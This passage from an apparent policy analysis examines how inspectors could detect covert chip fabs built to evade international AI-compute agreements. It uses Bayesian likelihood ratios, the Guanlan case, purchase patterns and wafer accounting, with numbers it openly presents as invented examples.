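Fabs usually neutralise used hydrofluoric acid with lime before they discharge the water, which produces the calcium fluoride sludge. The sludge is a weak clue, because glass etchers and metal finishers produce it too. An ultrapure water plant is also a weak clue, because drug companies and LED makers need one too.

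A load of 30 MW needs heavy power lines, which satellites can photograph. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that inspectors visit any site with unusually high power use. The proposal is meant for data centres but would also suit Fab B. Fab A's power use would not stand out from that of ordinary customers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. A fab looks different from a data centre because it has exhaust scrubbers and gas tanks, but at Fab A's size these could belong to any small factory.

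Power data are more useful when the fab's location is known. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellites and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Cleanroom fans may keep running in an idle fab to protect the tools, so inspectors should expect the load to fall substantially but not to zero.

Staff numbers have a large effect on the chance of a leak. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

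chance = 1 − 0.99^(number of people)

For 50 people this is 39%, and for 1,000 it is over 99.9%. If careful vetting cut each person's risk to 0.1%, the figures would be 5% and 63%. Most of the staff might not know the fab was breaking any rule, which would lower these figures. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could help build advanced chips. But Fab A needs much older skills, which many retired engineers have.

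### The Huawei-linked fabs in Guanlan

In 2025 the Financial Times identified three new fabs in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, and named Huawei as the main force behind them. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. The images showed factories in the same distinctive style going up quickly. Construction had begun in 2022, and by 2023 Huawei was rumoured to be involved in building five fabs, according to Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

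It was much harder to establish who ran the buildings and what they made. The Financial Times reported that Huawei was believed to run one of them to make 7 nm processors for phones and AI. The toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure were thought to run the other two. Sources told DigiTimes that the plant identified as Huawei's was more likely SwaySure's. If they were right, the Financial Times had found a fab but misidentified its operator and perhaps its product.

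Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities* notes that the Chinese company registry lists a city-owned investment company as SiCarrier's only owner. The link to Huawei appears instead in a US Commerce Department list, which gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases.

Tool purchases were also an uncertain measure of capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that Huawei bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its fabs and some to take apart and copy. Converting the whole sum into wafers a month would overestimate Huawei's output.

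Guanlan is an easy test for satellites because the owners put up large buildings in a suburb of a major city and didn't disguise them. Even there, the images weren't enough without information from people who knew what was happening inside.

### Turning signals into a probability

To combine signals, an investigator needs the odds that a site is a hidden fab, estimated before seeing any signals, and a likelihood ratio for each signal. The ratio is how often the signal appears at hidden fabs divided by how often it appears at other sites.

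The following numbers are invented to show the method. An investigator has a list of sites with some connection to electronics or chemicals, and expects one hidden fab like Fab A for every 1,000 innocent sites. One site on the list shows all three of these signals:

| Signal | Share of hidden fabs that show it | Share of innocent sites that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a used lithography tool | 80% | 8% | 10 |
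| Orders photoresist regularly | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Has a permit for arsine or phosphine | 40% | 5% | 8 |

If the signals are independent, the investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

odds = 1/1,000 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 0.4

probability = 0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 29%

So the site is probably innocent, even though the three signals together are 400 times more likely at a hidden fab than at an innocent site. But a 29% chance of finding a fab would easily justify a visit.

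Requiring all three signals would also miss most hidden fabs, because only 16% of them show all three (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). If investigators followed up any site with at least two signals, they would catch 60% of hidden fabs. But they would also check about 16 innocent sites in every 1,000, and the chance that a site they checked was a hidden fab would fall below 4%.

The starting odds matter as much as the signals. With one hidden fab per 100,000 innocent sites, the same three signals give a 0.4% probability that a site is a hidden fab. Nobody knows the right starting odds. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges a similar problem with covert AI projects. Members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain about their estimates.

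### Why 29% is too high

The calculation treats the signals as independent at innocent sites, which they are not. A university laboratory or sensor start-up that buys a stepper will also order resist, and it may need arsine for its implanter. A single lawful small fab then produces all three signals.

To see the effect, suppose that 20 of the 1,000 innocent sites are lawful small fabs, which show each signal as often as a hidden fab does. The overall false-alarm rates in the table stay the same. For every hidden fab on the list, the expected number of sites with all three signals is now:

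- 0.16 hidden fabs
- 3.2 lawful small fabs
- about 0.25 other innocent sites

The probability that a site with all three signals is a hidden fab falls from 29% to about 4%. Nearly nine in ten of these sites are lawful small fabs, and inspectors would have to visit about 23 to find one hidden fab.

More signals of the same kind, such as ultrapure water, fluoride waste or a cleanroom, would hardly help, because lawful fabs produce them too. With 20 lawful fabs for every hidden one, even proof that the site contained a fab would raise the probability that it was a hidden fab to only 1 in 21, or 4.8%. To raise it further, investigators need evidence that a lawful fab would be unlikely to produce.

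Counting repeated reports as separate evidence causes a similar error. OODA Loop, Heise and Sinocities all describe the Financial Times investigation of the Guanlan fabs. If that investigation raises the odds of a claim by a factor of five, someone who counted the three accounts separately would raise them by a factor of 125. Two intelligence agencies can make the same mistake when they unknowingly rely on the same informant.

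### How linked purchases help

One simple remedy is a list of lawful small fabs. If it covers 18 of the 20, investigators can set those aside, and the probability for an unlisted site rises from 4% to about 22%.

Linked purchases can help even more. A single company that buys a whole line may be an honest start-up, but it is more suspicious if three companies with no obvious connection each buy one tool and have it delivered to the same warehouse. Suppose investigators could find such a pattern at 30% of hidden fabs but only 1% of innocent sites. Because the pattern would be 30 times as likely at a hidden fab, finding it would raise the probability from 4% to 58%, or to 89% if they also had the list.

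| Evidence about the site | Probability of a hidden fab |
|---|---|
| Three signals, treated as independent | 29% |
| The same signals, allowing for lawful small fabs | 4% |
| Plus a list of most lawful small fabs | 22% |
| Plus purchases by separate companies for one address, without the list | 58% |
| Plus both | 89% |

The 89% depends on several guesses. If innocent companies shared delivery addresses 5% of the time, perhaps because they used the same storage firm, the ratio would fall to 6 and the probability to 63%.

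A false explanation from the owner would also be strong evidence. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. An investigator could ask a company why it bought an implanter and compare the answer with what it told the dealer. An honest company's answer might be confused, but it would seldom contradict the earlier one.

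### Fab B on its own site

Investigators would probably find Fab B's building before they had any evidence about its purpose. Suppose they know of ten large new fabs that all claim to make ordinary chips, and one of them is Fab B. The odds that any given building is Fab B start at 1 to 9, far higher than the 1 to 1,000 for Fab A, because so few sites are this large.

Ownership could be the next clue. If links to a restricted company are three times as common at fabs like Fab B as at ordinary ones, a fab with such links has a 25% chance of being Fab B, or odds of 3 to 9. Sales records for immersion resist could help more, since a 7 nm wafer needs far more immersion layers than a 28 nm one. If Fab B's level of orders is six times as likely at a 7 nm fab as at a 28 nm one, the odds become 18 to 9, or a probability of 67%.

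Shared causes are a smaller problem here because ownership and resist use are largely unrelated. However, only the resist suppliers have the sales figures, and without them investigators would be left with 25%. A teardown could prove that someone in China was making an unexplained 7 nm chip, but it might not show which of the ten buildings the chip came from.

### A fab inside a declared plant

The owner of Fab A could avoid most outside detection by running its wafers through a lawful fab. A declared 200 mm plant might report 30,000 wafer starts a month and secretly run another 1,000. Its power, water and resist use would rise by about 3%, which is well within normal variation. The plant already has a reason to buy every tool and chemical on the list, so each outside signal has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If one in 200 such plants hides a line, these signals leave the probability for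 any one of them at about 0.5%.

Counting lithography tools, which Wasil and colleagues suggest, would not reveal the extra wafers either. At the rates assumed earlier for Fab A, 20 steppers could expose up to 36,500 wafers a month. The declared production would therefore leave capacity for another 6,500, more than six times what Fab A needs.

Wafer accounts are a better check. The number of blank wafers the plant buys should match the total it finishes, scraps and keeps in stock. If it normally scraps 3% of its wafers, or 900 a month, the owner would have to report about twice that many to pass off the hidden wafers as scrap. An inspector could then ask to see the broken silicon. The owner could buy scrap elsewhere to make up the difference, since a thousand 200 mm wafers weigh only about 53 kg, but that would involve another supplier and more paperwork.

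A 7 nm line inside an ordinary advanced plant would have a larger effect on supplies. Suppose the plant starts 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and coats each one ten times with immersion resist. If it secretly replaces 5,000 of them with 7 nm wafers that need 40 coats each, its monthly total rises about 38%, from 400,000 coats to 550,000, while its reported wafer starts stay the same. The owner could blame test wafers or repeated exposures, but would need to explain an increase that large.

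Inspectors also need to look at where one plant ends and another begins. At SMIC, a wafer bridge links two buildings, so an inspector who counted wafers at the gate of only one could miss production that crossed the bridge. Comparing a fab with its plans, as Baker proposes, would reveal the bridge, but inspectors would then have to keep a single wafer count for both buildings.

Insiders are the other main source of evidence about a concealed line. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it needs several approvals. A manager who wanted secrecy would try to bypass those approvals and tell as few people as possible. If ten people knew, and each had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 10% a year.

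| Case | What outsiders would probably notice first | Probability in the example | Extra data that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A on its own site | A few purchases and permits | 4% | A list of lawful small fabs and delivery addresses for used tools (89%) |
| Fab A's wafers in a declared plant | Nothing unusual | 0.5% | Wafer accounts checked by inspectors, or an insider's report |
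| Fab B on its own site | The building | 25% with ownership links | Sales of immersion resist (67%) |
| 7 nm wafers in a declared plant | The building and its stated purpose | 10%, if one plant in ten does this | Sales of immersion resist (40%), then tool logs |

A government could start by listing the lawful small fabs, since local authorities already hold many of the permits it would need. The owner of Fab A might respond by registering as a sensor maker to get onto the list. Inspectors would then have the fab's address and could check whether it makes sensors.
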